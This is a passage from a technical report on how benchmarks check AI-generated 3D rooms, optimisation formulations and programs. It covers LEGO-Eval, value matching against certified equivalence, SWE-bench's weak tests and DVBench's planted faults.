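| Holodeck | 46.3% | 43.7% | 61.6% | 96.3% | 58.5% | 8.4% |
| LayoutGPT | 40.9% | 37.3% | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.2% | 6.9% |
| MANSION | 55.7% | 56.1% | 53.9% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 5.4% |
| I-Design | 11.0% | 4.1% | 63.7% | 92.7% | 34.2% | 3.8% |

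The best method met 60.6% of the constraints but met every constraint in a description only one time in ten. I-Design usually got the shape of the room right but its contents wrong. Its placement score is low partly because a missing object cannot be in the right place, so leaving out one object can violate several constraints.

The comparison across columns is not entirely fair, because I-Design, LayoutGPT and LayoutVLM do not generate complete rooms and Kang and colleagues used Holodeck to supply the rest. This probably explains why these three methods and Holodeck have similar scores for floor layout. MANSION, which generates its own rooms, was the best at choosing and placing objects.

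LEGO-Eval does not seem to have been too strict. In a sample of 100 rooms, human evaluators found seven that met every constraint, and LEGO-Eval found ten.

### Matching and counting objects

A checker has to recognise an object before it can count it. One of Kang and colleagues' descriptions requires a laptop and a flashlight that face the same way, but the room they tested had neither. A language model given only pictures wrongly reported that both objects were there and faced different ways. Another checker, SceneEval, mistook a black painting on the wall for the laptop. Both checkers correctly failed the room, but only by luck, because either could have passed it if the objects it wrongly detected had seemed to face the same way. LEGO-Eval correctly reported that both objects were missing.

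A checker can avoid most such mistakes by identifying objects from their records rather than their appearance or name. In VIGOR, each piece of equipment has a unique identifier and a link to a particular 3D model. Wang and colleagues validate their reference layouts by checking that all eleven identifiers are present, each with the correct 3D model, and their software rejects duplicates. A checker that read only the labels would accept a desk labelled "storage rack", and counting the objects would not reveal that a second rack had replaced the desk.

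Checking for objects by name can miss real errors or report false ones. Shi and colleagues deliberately misspelled a product name in a command to warehouse robots, asking for 14 "prodcut3" on a shelf. GPT-4o sometimes treated this as a new product instead of recognising product 3, and the system succeeded in eight out of ten attempts. Shi and colleagues could detect the failures because they compared the final contents of the shelves with a list written by a person. A checker that took its list of products from GPT-4o's output might have made the same mistake. A checker that requires an exact match would fail a model for writing "refrigerator" where the answer key has "fridge". It is safer to match each name to a record first and then count the records.

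Some requests do not give a number. When Ying and colleagues list the objects in a description, they count "three chairs" as three but "chairs" as one entry. This avoids inventing a requirement, but a checker using such a list could pass a dining room with a single chair. Requiring at least two would be closer to what most people mean.

### When an object is there but does not work

A room can have every required object and still be useless to a robot. Ying and colleagues gave 30 room descriptions to 12 systems and tested what a simulated robot could do in the resulting rooms. Their 203 tasks involve opening a door, pushing a piece of furniture, or placing a small block on a surface and sliding it. For example, the robot has to open a mini fridge's door by at least 60 degrees and keep it open for a second.

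Across 12 systems, there were 2,436 combinations of room and task. In 1,534 of them (63%), the robot could not attempt the task because a required object was missing or lacked something it needed to work. One fridge looked normal but had no hinge, and other fridges had doors that moved by less than half a degree.

To separate these cases, a language model gave each attempt a score.

| Score | Meaning |
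|---|---|
| 0 | The object is missing |
| 2 | The object is present but cannot be used for the task |
| 4 | The object has the physical properties the task needs |
| 6 | The robot started the task |
| 8 | The robot made substantial progress |
| 10 | The robot completed the task |

LayoutGPT and LayoutVLM both averaged exactly 2. Their rooms contained every object the robot needed, but the robot could use none of them. They would score 100% for object coverage on these objects, even though they scored zero for successful use. ATISS, an older system, also completed no tasks, but its average of 0.72 implies that only about 36% of the objects were present, so its developers would need to fix a different problem.

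A room can also seem physically sound but fail when a robot tries to use it. In rooms from a system called SAGE, 98% of objects stayed in place under gravity, but the robot completed only 11.5% of the tasks. It completed the most tasks in rooms from the coding agent Claude Code, at 36.9%, followed by those from Codex, another coding agent, at 27.8%. The gap between these two is uncertain because there were only 30 rooms per system. The tasks were possible, since the robot completed all ten matching tasks tried in rooms from existing simulators.

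Ying and colleagues did not add missing hinges or other physical properties, and seven of the 12 systems produced rooms in which the robot could do nothing. This test is right for a robot developer but would be wrong for an architect who only wants to see how a room might look and would accept a fridge without a hinge. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide whether the task requires an object to be present, to be in the right place or to work, and state this in the instruction.

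### Checking that everything else was left alone

Coverage and goal condition recall measure only what the task requires. A robot that puts a potato and a knife in the sink as asked, but also throws away a laptop, still achieves every goal condition. Precision doesn't detect the mistake either, because the laptop is missing and was never on the list of required objects.

To find such damage, a checker has to compare the whole scene before and after the task. In one of Ying and colleagues' tests, the robot pushed a chair and two books fell off a nearby table. A check on the chair alone would have missed the fallen books. Once everything has settled, they measure side effects as the percentage of all objects in the room that have moved without reason, lost their support, left the room or become stuck inside another object. The chair's movement does not count, because the task required it, but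 the chair still fails if it ends up inside a wall.

The average was 12.5% for Claude Code's rooms and 1.1% for SAGE's. SAGE's rooms are not necessarily safer to work in, because the averages cover only the tasks that the robot could attempt, which differed between systems. The percentage also depends on how many objects are in the room. Two fallen books are 20% of ten objects but 5% of 40.

A stricter way to detect side effects is to compare the whole end state with a stored one, as ThinkingBox-Bench does with its hash of the database. Similarly, the robots in Shi and colleagues' warehouse succeed only if the products on all the shelves match a distribution that a person wrote down. This detects a robot that fills one shelf correctly but disturbs another. However, the command "There should be 7 product 1 in shelf 3" does not specify which shelf the products should come from. If two shelves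 have enough, robots that take them from a different shelf than the written distribution assumes would fail despite doing what the user asked.

A more flexible method is to list the changes that the task permits and fail any work that makes others. For the warehouse command, the list could allow product 1 to leave any shelf but require every other product to stay where it was. The list must include every harmless change, such as a new entry in a log file, or the checker will reject good work. If the list is too broad, the checker will accept the damage it was meant to catch.

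## Comparing a generated optimisation model with a correct one

Someone with a planning problem can ask a language model for a plan, or can ask it to state the problem mathematically, then use a solver to find the best plan. The second approach suits a business that faces the same problem every day with new figures. The mathematical statement, called an optimisation model or a formulation, consists of variables that stand for the decisions, constraints that limit them, and an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise.

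Benchmarks for this task give a language model a word problem, run the code it writes and let a solver find the best value of the objective. Most then compare only that value with a stored one, a kind of final-answer scoring called value matching. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces value matching to benchmarks of mathematical word problems, which score a single number. The first benchmark for optimisation modelling, NL4Opt, instead compared each formulation's coefficients with those of a correct one. Value matching is simpler, and variable names and the order of constraints don't affect the best value.

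### A missing limit and a change of units

Suppose a bakery earns $3 on each tray of bread and $2 on each tray of cakes. Its oven holds four trays, it has flour for three trays of bread, and it can sell at most two trays of cakes. If x is the number of trays of bread and y the number of trays of cakes, the correct formulation is

maximise 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, y ≤ 2, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The best plan is three trays of bread and one of cakes, which earns $11. Doubling the oven limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the flour limit, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no plan can earn more.

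The proof does not use the limit on cakes, so if a language model leaves out y ≤ 2, the solver still returns 11 and value matching passes the formulation. But the formulation allows plans the bakery can't use, such as no bread and four trays of cakes, the point (0, 4).

| Formulation | Best value with flour for 3 trays | Best value with flour for 1 tray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 at (3, 1) | 7 at (1, 2) |
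| Without y ≤ 2 | 11 at (3, 1) | 9 at (1, 3) |
| Correct, with the objective in cents | 1,100 at (3, 1) | 700 at (1, 2) |

The omission does no harm if the bakery only needs a plan for today, but if the bakery reuses the formulation when flour is short, it will bake a tray of cakes that it can't sell.

The version in cents gives the right plan every day, but value matching rejects it because 1,100 is not 11. Benchmark authors can avoid this by stating the unit in the task. They can also recalculate the value of the solver's plan with the correct objective, as ConstraintBench does. Three trays of bread and one of cakes would then score 11 whatever unit the language model chose. The formulation without y ≤ 2 would still pass on the first day's figures, because its plan that day is good.

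Sometimes the value contains no useful information. If the bakery only needs a workable plan, the objective can be a constant such as 0, and every formulation that allows a plan returns 0. If a customer insists on five trays of bread, no plan is possible, and the correct and faulty formulations both return "infeasible".

### How often a matching value hides an error

These examples show that value matching can fail, but not how often. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements in *OptArgus*. They gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and experts in operations research examined the written formulation and the code in all 6,292 responses. The value was right in 4,788 responses, but 580 of these (12%) contained an error. The share varied widely between models, as these six show.

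| Language model | Right value | Fully correct | Share of right values that hid an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |

Value matching would have ranked SIRL, a small model trained specifically for optimisation, first of the 13. By the experts' judgement it came seventh.

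Across all the responses, the most common errors were in the variables, such as allowing fractions of something that comes only in whole units. This error would not show in the bakery example either, because a formulation that allows fractions still returns 11 at (3, 1) even if the bakery can bake only whole trays. With flour for two and a half trays of bread, the same formulation would give 2.5 trays of bread and 1.5 of cakes, for $10.50, but the best plan in whole trays is two of each, for $10.

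Some of the errors behind the 12% may have been in the written formulation and not in the code, so the figure is not exactly the share of faulty programs. Li and colleagues also excluded the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the problems were too easy for these models to make many errors. The rate for such models on harder problems is unknown.

False rejections seem to be much rarer. All 4,208 responses that the experts judged fully correct also had the right value, so changes of units evidently caused few false rejections in this set. However, the experts had correct formulations to compare against, which may have made them less willing to accept a response with a different value.

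### Trying several sets of figures

The simplest remedy is to solve both formulations again with different numbers, as in the last column of the bakery table. This requires problems whose numbers are separate from their wording. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) created such a set, Bench4Opt, in *ORGEval*. It has 394 problem descriptions, each with its own data file.

Testing a model with new figures reveals a missing constraint only if that constraint would have changed the best value. In the bakery example, this happens when there is flour for fewer than two trays of bread. If the flour limit is drawn at random between 0 and 4, each draw has a 50% chance of exposing the error, and five draws will all miss it about 3% of the time. Draws between 2 and 4 will never expose it.

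Random figures also tend to make problems impossible to solve. Wang and colleagues used five random sets of figures to test formulations written by four language models. For more than 60% of the formulations, the figures left no feasible plan, so there were no values to compare. Of the rest, 5.9% passed with some figures and failed with others, so a benchmark with only one set could have passed them. Choosing figures so that each constraint affects the best plan at least once would probably be more effective.

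### Matching the structure

Wang and colleagues' method, ORGEval, compares formulations without solving them. It converts each formulation into a graph, with one point for each variable and one for each constraint. A line joins each variable to every constraint it appears in and carries its coefficient in that constraint. Each constraint's point also carries its limit, and each variable's point carries its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number. The correct bakery formulation has two variable points and three constraint points, leaving aside x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The faulty one has only two constraint points, so ORGEval rejects it whatever numbers the problem uses.

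To compare two graphs, the program gives each point a colour based on that point's data, then repeatedly updates the colours according to the neighbouring points and the coefficients on the lines. If the two graphs end up with different colours, the formulations are different. Matching colours do not always prove that the formulations match, because the method can't tell some symmetrical graphs apart. But Wang and colleagues proved that matching colours are sufficient under a certain condition, which every reference formulation in Bench4Opt meets.

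The comparison took an average of 32 seconds on 25 problems that no solver had yet solved, for which value matching is impossible. For every formulation, it gave the same verdict with all five sets of figures. This shows that the method is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct, since a test that rejected everything would be just as consistent.

ORGEval's main weakness is that it rejects some correct formulations. It accepts differences in variable names and in the order of variables and constraints, but no others. It would reject a bakery formulation with the oven limit written as 2x + 2y ≤ 8, or with the unnecessary constraint x ≤ 4, though neither change affects which plans are allowed. Wang and colleagues chose this strictness because they want formulations to follow the wording of the problem closely.

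In *SOVER*, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) measured how often a similar graph comparison recognises equivalent formulations. They tested it on pairs in which the second formulation was a harmless rewriting of the first. The table shows five kinds of rewriting, with bakery examples added.

| Harmless change | Bakery example | Pairs that graph matching accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | Write b for x | 243 of 243 |
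| Rescale the objective | Use cents | 243 of 243 |
| Add a variable for unused capacity | Replace y ≤ 2 with y + s = 2, s ≥ 0 | 51 of 243 |
| Substitute one variable for another | Use the total t = x + y instead of y | 51 of 243 |
| Move the objective into a constraint | Maximise z, with z = 3x + 2y | 0 of 243 |

Their version evidently treated the objective's coefficients less strictly than ORGEval, which would reject the change to cents. Their version also correctly rejected all 243 pairs in which the second formulation lacked a constraint that did not affect the best plan. Structural matching therefore catches this kind of omission, which value matching misses, but it also rejects much correct work.

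### Auditing the parts

Another option is to check the variables, constraints and objective separately. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) calculate precision and recall for the variables and the constraints. In an aircraft assignment problem, a language model found the exact optimal value but got only two of the four constraints right. It left out the capacity limits and the rule that each variable must be 0 or 1, and it added a rule that no variable can be negative. Its recall for the constraints was therefore 2/4 and its precision 2/3.

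These scores show where the errors are, but they depend on how one decides whether two constraints are the same. The added constraint was a weaker form of the missing one, since 0 and 1 are both non-negative, but Refai and Ahmed's method counts them as one surplus constraint and one missing constraint.

Li and colleagues' OptArgus needs only the word problem, the written formulation and the code, not a correct formulation to compare them with. Its language-model agents include separate specialists that look for errors in the objective, variables, constraints and translation into code, and a coordinator that decides which specialists to call. They work from a list of 83 kinds of error, such as turning "exactly two" into "at most two", or writing a constraint in the formulation but not in the code.

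OptArgus reported no errors on 85.3% of 484 correct formulations, compared with 48.3% for a single agent with the same list. On 1,266 formulations with one deliberately inserted error, its first finding was in the correct category, out of four, 76.7% of the time and named the exact error 40.3% of the time.

OptArgus is useful for debugging but not accurate enough to decide a score. Suppose 100 formulations give the right value but 12 of them are wrong, as in Li and colleagues' data. At the same false-alarm rate, OptArgus would wrongly flag about 13 of the 88 correct ones. Even if it found all 12 errors, about half of its warnings would be false.

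An agent may omit the same constraint from both its program and its own tests, so a separate audit can still help. In *VERAS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added separate checks to a coding agent, which passed 43.0% of tasks on ORAgentBench, compared with a published 35.5% for the same language model in another agent program. They had used results from the benchmark during development, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

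### Seven questions instead of one verdict

The bakery examples are hard to mark as simply right or wrong, because one has the right value but allows the wrong plans, and the other has the wrong value but allows the right plans. In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) therefore ask seven separate questions, labelled E0 to E6. The last two columns give the true answers for the two bakery formulations.

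| Relation | Question | Without y ≤ 2 | In cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Does the code run and produce a readable formulation? | Yes | Yes |
| E1 | Is there a valid way to pair its variables with the reference's? | Yes | Yes |
| E2 | Do both formulations allow the same plans? | No | Yes |
| E3 | If one has extra variables, do both allow the same plans once these are removed? | Not applicable | Not applicable |
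| E4 | Do both objectives rank plans in the same order? | Yes | Yes |
| E5 | Is the best value the same? | Yes | No |
| E6 | Are the best plans the same? | Yes | Yes |

A formulation can fail E2 and pass E5, or the reverse, so the questions are not successively stricter tests. E2 and E4 matter most to someone who will use a formulation repeatedly, because if both formulations always allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, they always have the same best plans.

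### Certificates and witnesses

ModelEquivBench answers yes or no only if it has evidence that another program can check. Evidence for a positive answer about plans or values is called a certificate. The bakery calculation is an example, because adding twice the oven limit to the flour limit proves that no plan earns more than $11, and the plan (3, 1) earns $11. Anyone can check this with arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

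A certificate that two formulations allow the same plans works similarly. Suppose a language model adds the constraint 2x + y ≤ 7 to the correct bakery formulation. The oven limit and the flour limit add up to exactly this, so it rules out nothing new. In general, a constraint aᵀx ≤ b follows from a set of constraints Gx ≤ h if there are multipliers μ, none of them negative, such that

Gᵀμ = a and hᵀμ ≤ b

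For 2x + y ≤ 7, the multipliers are 1 for the oven limit, 1 for the flour limit and 0 for the rest. For each constraint in either formulation, the software looks for multipliers to apply to the other formulation's constraints. If it finds them all, the two formulations allow the same plans. It uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

A witness proves a difference. The point (0, 4) meets every constraint of the faulty formulation but violates y ≤ 2.

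The multipliers for the best value are not enough when variables must be whole numbers, because the true best value may be lower than the bound they prove. For small problems in which every variable is 0 or 1, the software can instead test every combination, such as the 32 combinations of five variables.

### Why the answer may be "unknown"

It is easier to prove that two formulations allow the same plans than to prove that they do not. The software can prove that they match by finding one pairing of the variables that works, but to prove that they differ it has to rule out every pairing, since the language model may have used x for cakes and y for bread. In the bakery example, (0, 4) rules out the natural pairing. If the names are swapped, the same point means four trays of bread, which breaks the flour limit.

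Seven variables can have up to 5,040 pairings. The software returns "no" for E2 only if the problem has at most seven variables and none of them is restricted to 0 or 1. For larger problems, it returns "unknown" unless it can prove a yes. It also returns "unknown" if it finds no valid pairing, reaches its 120-second limit or encounters a kind of mathematics it can't handle. It never returns "no" for E6, and it can prove a yes only in certain cases. For the bakery formulation without y ≤ 2, it would return "unknown" for E6 even though the best plans are the same.

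An "unknown" result therefore does not mean the language model failed. A benchmark would penalise formulations for being large or unusual if it counted these results as wrong, and would accept errors if it counted them as right.

### What the certified comparison found

Zhu and Xu tested three language models on 173 problems from Bench4Opt, each with a structured and an unstructured description, for 346 cases per model. Each model had one attempt at each case.

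| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and produced a readable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Variables paired with the reference's | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Same plans allowed (certified) | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Different plans allowed (certified) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Different best values (certified) | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Ran, but certified wrong on at least one relation | 49 | 35 | 25 |
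| Structural matching rejected a pair that allows the same plans | 25 | 8 | 18 |

Between 13% and 22% of the formulations that ran were certified wrong on at least one relation, so running without an error is weak evidence of correctness. These are minimum figures, because the software did not determine whether the plans were the same in 325 of the 571 cases with paired variables. However, a harmless change of units would also count as wrong, since it changes the best value. Most of the certified errors were different best values, which value matching is also designed to find.

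Structural matching rejected 51 (22%) of the 233 pairs that allowed the same plans. Some of these rejections may have been right, because two formulations can allow the same plans but have different objectives. Others were clearly wrong. In one case with five yes-or-no variables, structural matching rejected a formulation by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that passed every applicable question, but accepted an equally correct formulation that the same model wrote from the other description of the problem.

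### No false acceptances in 13 chances

Zhu and Xu found no case in which value matching accepted a formulation that certainly allowed different plans. Only 13 formulations had a certified difference in plans, so this result does not clearly contradict Li and colleagues, in whose data value matching passed 580 of 2,084 faulty responses (28%). At that rate, value matching would have accepted three or four of the 13, so finding none is a little surprising.

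There are several possible reasons. The 13 were all small problems without yes-or-no variables, and some may be the same problem attempted by different models. Zhu and Xu's value matching was also inconclusive for 166 of the 686 formulations that ran, and some of the 13 may be among them. In at least one case, it also departed from the usual method by comparing the best values with fractions allowed, even though the variables had to be 0 or 1. Li and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how often value matching accepts errors, because they cover far more faulty formulations.

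### Two questions and a search for counterexamples

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's own method, SOVER, checks only whether two formulations allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. For linear problems, it uses a program called Z3 to search for a plan that only one formulation allows, then for two plans that the formulations rank differently. If Z3 proves that neither exists, the formulations have the same best plans. SOVER accepts the bakery formulation in cents and rejects the one without y ≤ 2.

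SOVER was right on 2,173 of 2,178 pairs, including 242 of the 243 with a rescaled objective and 241 of the 243 with a missing constraint that did not affect the best plan. But most pairs consisted of a correct formulation and a systematically altered copy of it. Language models make more varied mistakes, so SOVER may be less accurate on a real benchmark. It also relies on a language model to match the variables, and an incomplete match caused its only error on a separate set of 150 nonlinear problems.

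SOVER can also compare formulations in which some figures are left as symbols, whereas ModelEquivBench compares them with the figures filled in. If the bakery's oven held two trays instead of four, nobody could bake more than two trays of cakes, and leaving out y ≤ 2 would make no difference. ModelEquivBench would correctly find that the two formulations allow the same plans, but the one without y ≤ 2 could allow too many trays of cakes once the bakery bought a bigger oven. With the oven's capacity left as a symbol, SOVER's search would include bigger ovens and could find the difference. Like value matching, a certified comparison that uses fixed figures works best if the figures are carefully chosen.

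### When the reference is wrong

All of these methods except OptArgus need a correct answer or formulation to compare against, and many benchmarks contain faulty ones. Xiao and colleagues asked 11 experts to check seven sets of optimisation problems, and at least three experts confirmed each error. They found errors in at least 8% of the problems in EasyLP, 26% in NL4Opt and 54% in IndustryOR. Some descriptions were illogical, some had figures that made the problem unsolvable, and some stored answers were wrong.

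If the stored answer is wrong, value matching rejects correct work. Certification doesn't help, because it would only prove that the correct formulation differs from the wrong reference. In six of the seven sets, the share of faulty problems was higher than the 12% of matching values that hid an error in Li and colleagues' study. For those sets, correcting the problems and answers would probably improve the scores more than a better comparison method would.

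## Testing generated programs beyond whether they run

Two programs can do the same job with very different code, so a benchmark can rarely judge a generated program by comparing it with a stored one. It has to test the program, and each kind of test establishes something different. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```
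def largest(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > result:
            result = n
    return result
```

For the list 3, 7, 2, the function correctly returns 7. For the list −5, −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. The mistake is starting from 0 instead of the first number.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|---|
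| The program compiles | The code follows the rules of the language | What the code does | Pass |
| It runs | It does not crash on the inputs tried | Whether the output is right | Pass |
| It passes sample tests | The output is right for those inputs | Every other input | Pass, if the tests use only positive numbers |
| Its tests reject planted faults | The tests can detect those particular faults | Whether they would detect others | Depends on the tests |
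| It keeps structural rules | The code has the required organisation | Whether it works | Pass, for a rule such as "use no built-in functions" |
| It has a proved property | The property is true for every input the proof covers | Whether the user needed that property | Pass, for "no number in the list is larger than the result" |

### Repairs that passed SWE-bench's tests

SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. It runs tests written by each project's developers and uses their official repair as the reference solution. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, and two smaller sets, Lite and Verified, have 300 and 500. For Verified, 93 software developers working with OpenAI checked the tasks for vague descriptions and tests that would reject correct repairs.

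Wrong repairs can also pass tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. One of its functions, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, needed to handle missing data. The developers' test used data with values missing from both x and y. An agent built by IBM changed the function to remove missing values from x and y separately, and to stop with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. This repair passed the test, but the function fails when a value is missing only from x.

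To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran these on the official repair and on every agent's repair that had passed the original tests. If an agent's repair behaved differently from the official one, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found 36 tasks with weak tests, 26 of them in Verified, despite the earlier review by 93 developers.

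Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. It could not handle a result that ran over two lines of the log, and it sometimes recorded a comment as the name of a test. The fault caused errors in the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both sets.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong repairs that had passed | 176 | 169 |
| Exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
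| Exposed by fixing the log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Some repairs failed both ways, so the middle rows add up to more than the totals. In Verified, only the log reader exposed 77 of the 169 wrong repairs, so better tests alone would have missed almost half of them. The true number of wrong repairs is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved, and the new tests may have gaps.

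Most changes in rank were small. On the Lite leaderboard of December 2024, no agent moved more than three places. On Verified, the leader, Amazon Q Developer Agent, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which had been second with 54.2%.

Agents have improved considerably since then. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026), a study of how agents handle rules about a program's structure, described agents as approaching saturation on SWE-bench. When the best agents all score close to the maximum, a scoring error of one or two percentage points can decide which ranks first.

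### Planting faults to test the tests

Yu and colleagues could find weak tests because agents had already produced hundreds of wrong repairs. Test writers without such a collection can create wrong programs themselves, a method called mutation testing. They change one detail of a correct program and run the tests on the altered version. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault.

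A correct version of the function above would start from the first number in the list. Changing it to start from 0 is a good planted fault, because tests with only positive numbers would miss it, which shows that they are incomplete. Changing ">" to "≥" would be useless, because the function would still return the same result for every list.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses planted faults to score agents that write tests for computer chips. Before manufacturing a chip, engineers simulate its design and use a testbench to check that it behaves as specified. A testbench is a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design, predicts the correct outputs and reports an error if the design's outputs differ. In DVBench, the agent has to write the whole testbench itself, including the reference model, which is the part that predicts the outputs.

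The benchmark has 95 tasks, from simple calculating circuits to whole processors. The agent receives the specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, but cannot see the design's code. It can run its testbench on the correct version, known as the golden design, and read the results. It learns nothing about the planted faults or its score until it submits its work.

Experts reviewed the ten planted faults for each task and kept only those that cause a visible difference with permitted inputs. In one task, a queue stores up to eight numbers and releases them in the order they arrived. One planted fault makes the queue ignore a number that matches the one before it. To detect this, a testbench has to send the same number twice in a row. Random inputs would almost never do so, because two random 32-bit numbers match about once in 4.3 billion tries.

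A submission succeeds only if it passes five checks. These are the results for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 13 pairings of agent program and model.

| Check | Requirement | Tasks passed out of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The testbench compiles with the fixed settings | 95 | 100% |
| Golden design | It reports no errors on the correct design | 90 | 94.74% |
| Planted faults | It detects all ten | 53 | 55.79% |
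| Independent replay | The reference model makes no wrong predictions on inputs chosen by the benchmark | 67 | 70.53% |
| Coverage | At least 90% on each of four measures | 35 | 36.84% |
| Overall success | All five | 20 | 21.05% |

The planted faults rule out a testbench that never reports an error, and the golden design rules out one that always does.

On average, GPT-6 Astra's testbenches detected 85.79% of the faults, so many of the testbenches that failed this check missed only one or two faults. The ranking at the top is uncertain because Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 19 tasks, one fewer than the top system.

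### What test coverage adds

DVBench uses four measures of test coverage, the share of a program that its tests exercise.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Line | Lines of code that ran |
| Branch | Alternative paths that the tests took, such as both outcomes of an "if" |
| Condition | True and false cases of the individual conditions within a decision |
| Toggle | Individual signals that switched between 0 and 1 |

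Tests with high coverage can still miss an error. Testing the function at the start of this section with the list 3, 7, 2 runs every line and takes both branches, because 7 is larger than 3 but 2 is not larger than 7. Line and branch coverage are both 100%, but the test misses the function's mistake with negative numbers.

The same happened in DVBench, where GPT-6 Astra met all four coverage thresholds on 35 tasks. It detected all ten faults on 25 of these and had an exact reference model on 29, but only 20 tasks passed both checks. Meeting the thresholds was not necessary for finding the faults either, since the testbenches for another 28 tasks detected all ten without meeting them.

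Without the coverage requirement, the success rate would have been between 41% and 44% instead of 21%. In the results for individual tasks, 22 submissions accepted the golden design, detected all ten faults and had a reference model with a listed accuracy of 100.0%, but failed because of coverage. Up to three of these reference models may have made a few errors that rounding hides. Four of the 22 submissions missed a single threshold by less than one percentage point.

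Requiring coverage still makes sense because ten faults cannot represent every possible mistake, and a testbench cannot detect a fault in code that it never runs. But the requirement may be unfair on some tasks. For a circuit that controls a VGA display, at least four pairings of agent program and model, using three different models, had identical coverage on all four measures, including 52.9% for toggle coverage. All four detected every fault and had exact reference models. The identical coverage suggests a limit in the task, such as signals that permitted inputs cannot switch. However, Qian and colleagues included a task only if the experts' own testbench exceeded 90% on every measure, so the agents may all have missed the same thing.

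### A fault that survived 16,423 comparisons

GPT-6 Astra wrote a testbench for the queue that met every coverage threshold, and its reference model made no errors, but the testbench detected only four of the ten faults.

One of the faults it missed concerns timing. A chip's clock signal alternates between low and high, and this queue should store its input only at the moment the clock rises. The faulty version keeps accepting changes for as long as the clock is high. The agent's testbench changed the input only when the clock was falling or low, so it never exposed the fault. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

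| | Agent's test | A test that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Input while the clock is low | 5 | 5 |
| Input as the clock rises | 5 | 5 |
| Input while the clock is high | 5 | Changes to 9 |
| Number stored by the correct queue | 5 | 5 |
| Number stored by the faulty queue | 5 | 9 |

After its testbench first accepted the golden design, the agent added tests of the reset signal, which raised the number of comparisons from 15,913 to 16,423. None of the extra comparisons could reveal this fault, because the input still never changed while the clock was high. The agent submitted its work after 15 of its 300 permitted turns. It had no sign that anything was wrong, because running tests on a correct design cannot show which faults the tests would miss.

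Qian and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-6 Astra's failures from an earlier round of the evaluation. They attributed 35 to insufficient testing, 13 to errors in the reference model and two to simulations that took too long. The testing failures were spread almost evenly among boundary values, interactions between operations, and timing or resets. In one boundary case, a network filter should have accepted a particular type code. The agent checked that the filter rejected other codes but did not test one that differed only in the last bit, so it missed a fault in how the filter read that bit.

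The agents evidently need to choose inputs to expose a particular mistake. For example, someone testing the queue would have to consider what would happen if it stored its input at the wrong time, and then change the input at that time.

### Passing the correct design with a wrong reference model

On 26 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's testbench accepted the golden design even though the testbench's reference model was not exact. This can happen because the agent chooses both the inputs and when to compare outputs. For example, suppose an agent tests a correct "largest number" function using a reference model that wrongly starts from 0. If the agent tries only positive numbers, every prediction will match the function's output.

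DVBench therefore also runs the reference model separately, feeding it and the golden design the same input sequences and comparing their outputs. The agent has not seen these sequences, and a single wrong prediction fails the check. As earlier cases showed, an agent's own tests can share a mistake with its code, and this check can detect such mistakes directly.

Of the 26 models, eight were right at more than 99% of the points compared, seven at between 65% and 99%, and 11 at fewer than half. An engineer who reused one of the worst models with new inputs could get many false alarms about a correct design.

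In the most striking case, a circuit for the encryption method DES, the testbench had 100% coverage on all four measures and detected all ten faults, but its reference model was right at only 47.5% of the points. GPT-6.1 Sol's reference model for the same task, also written in Codex, scored 47.5% too. The two reference models may contain the same mistake, or the specification may be unclear about something that the replay checks. Finding out which would require reading the mismatched outputs.

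Qian and colleagues explain one error, in a circuit that shares a memory between several users. The agent's reference model assumed the wrong default value for a signal that controls which bits to write when the circuit was idle. The testbench for this task also detected all ten faults. Such an error may matter little for finding faults in the design, but it matters to anyone who needs an exact description of the design's behaviour.

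Even an exact model only reproduces the golden design. The queue's original source had no specification, so the benchmark's specification describes what the existing code does. If that code contained a mistake, the specification could include it as correct behaviour.

### Programs that must have a particular structure

A program can produce correct outputs and still be unacceptable to the team that maintains it. A company might require all its programs to use the same database, or to keep the code that handles web requests separate from the code that stores data. Testing a program's outputs would not show whether it follows these rules.

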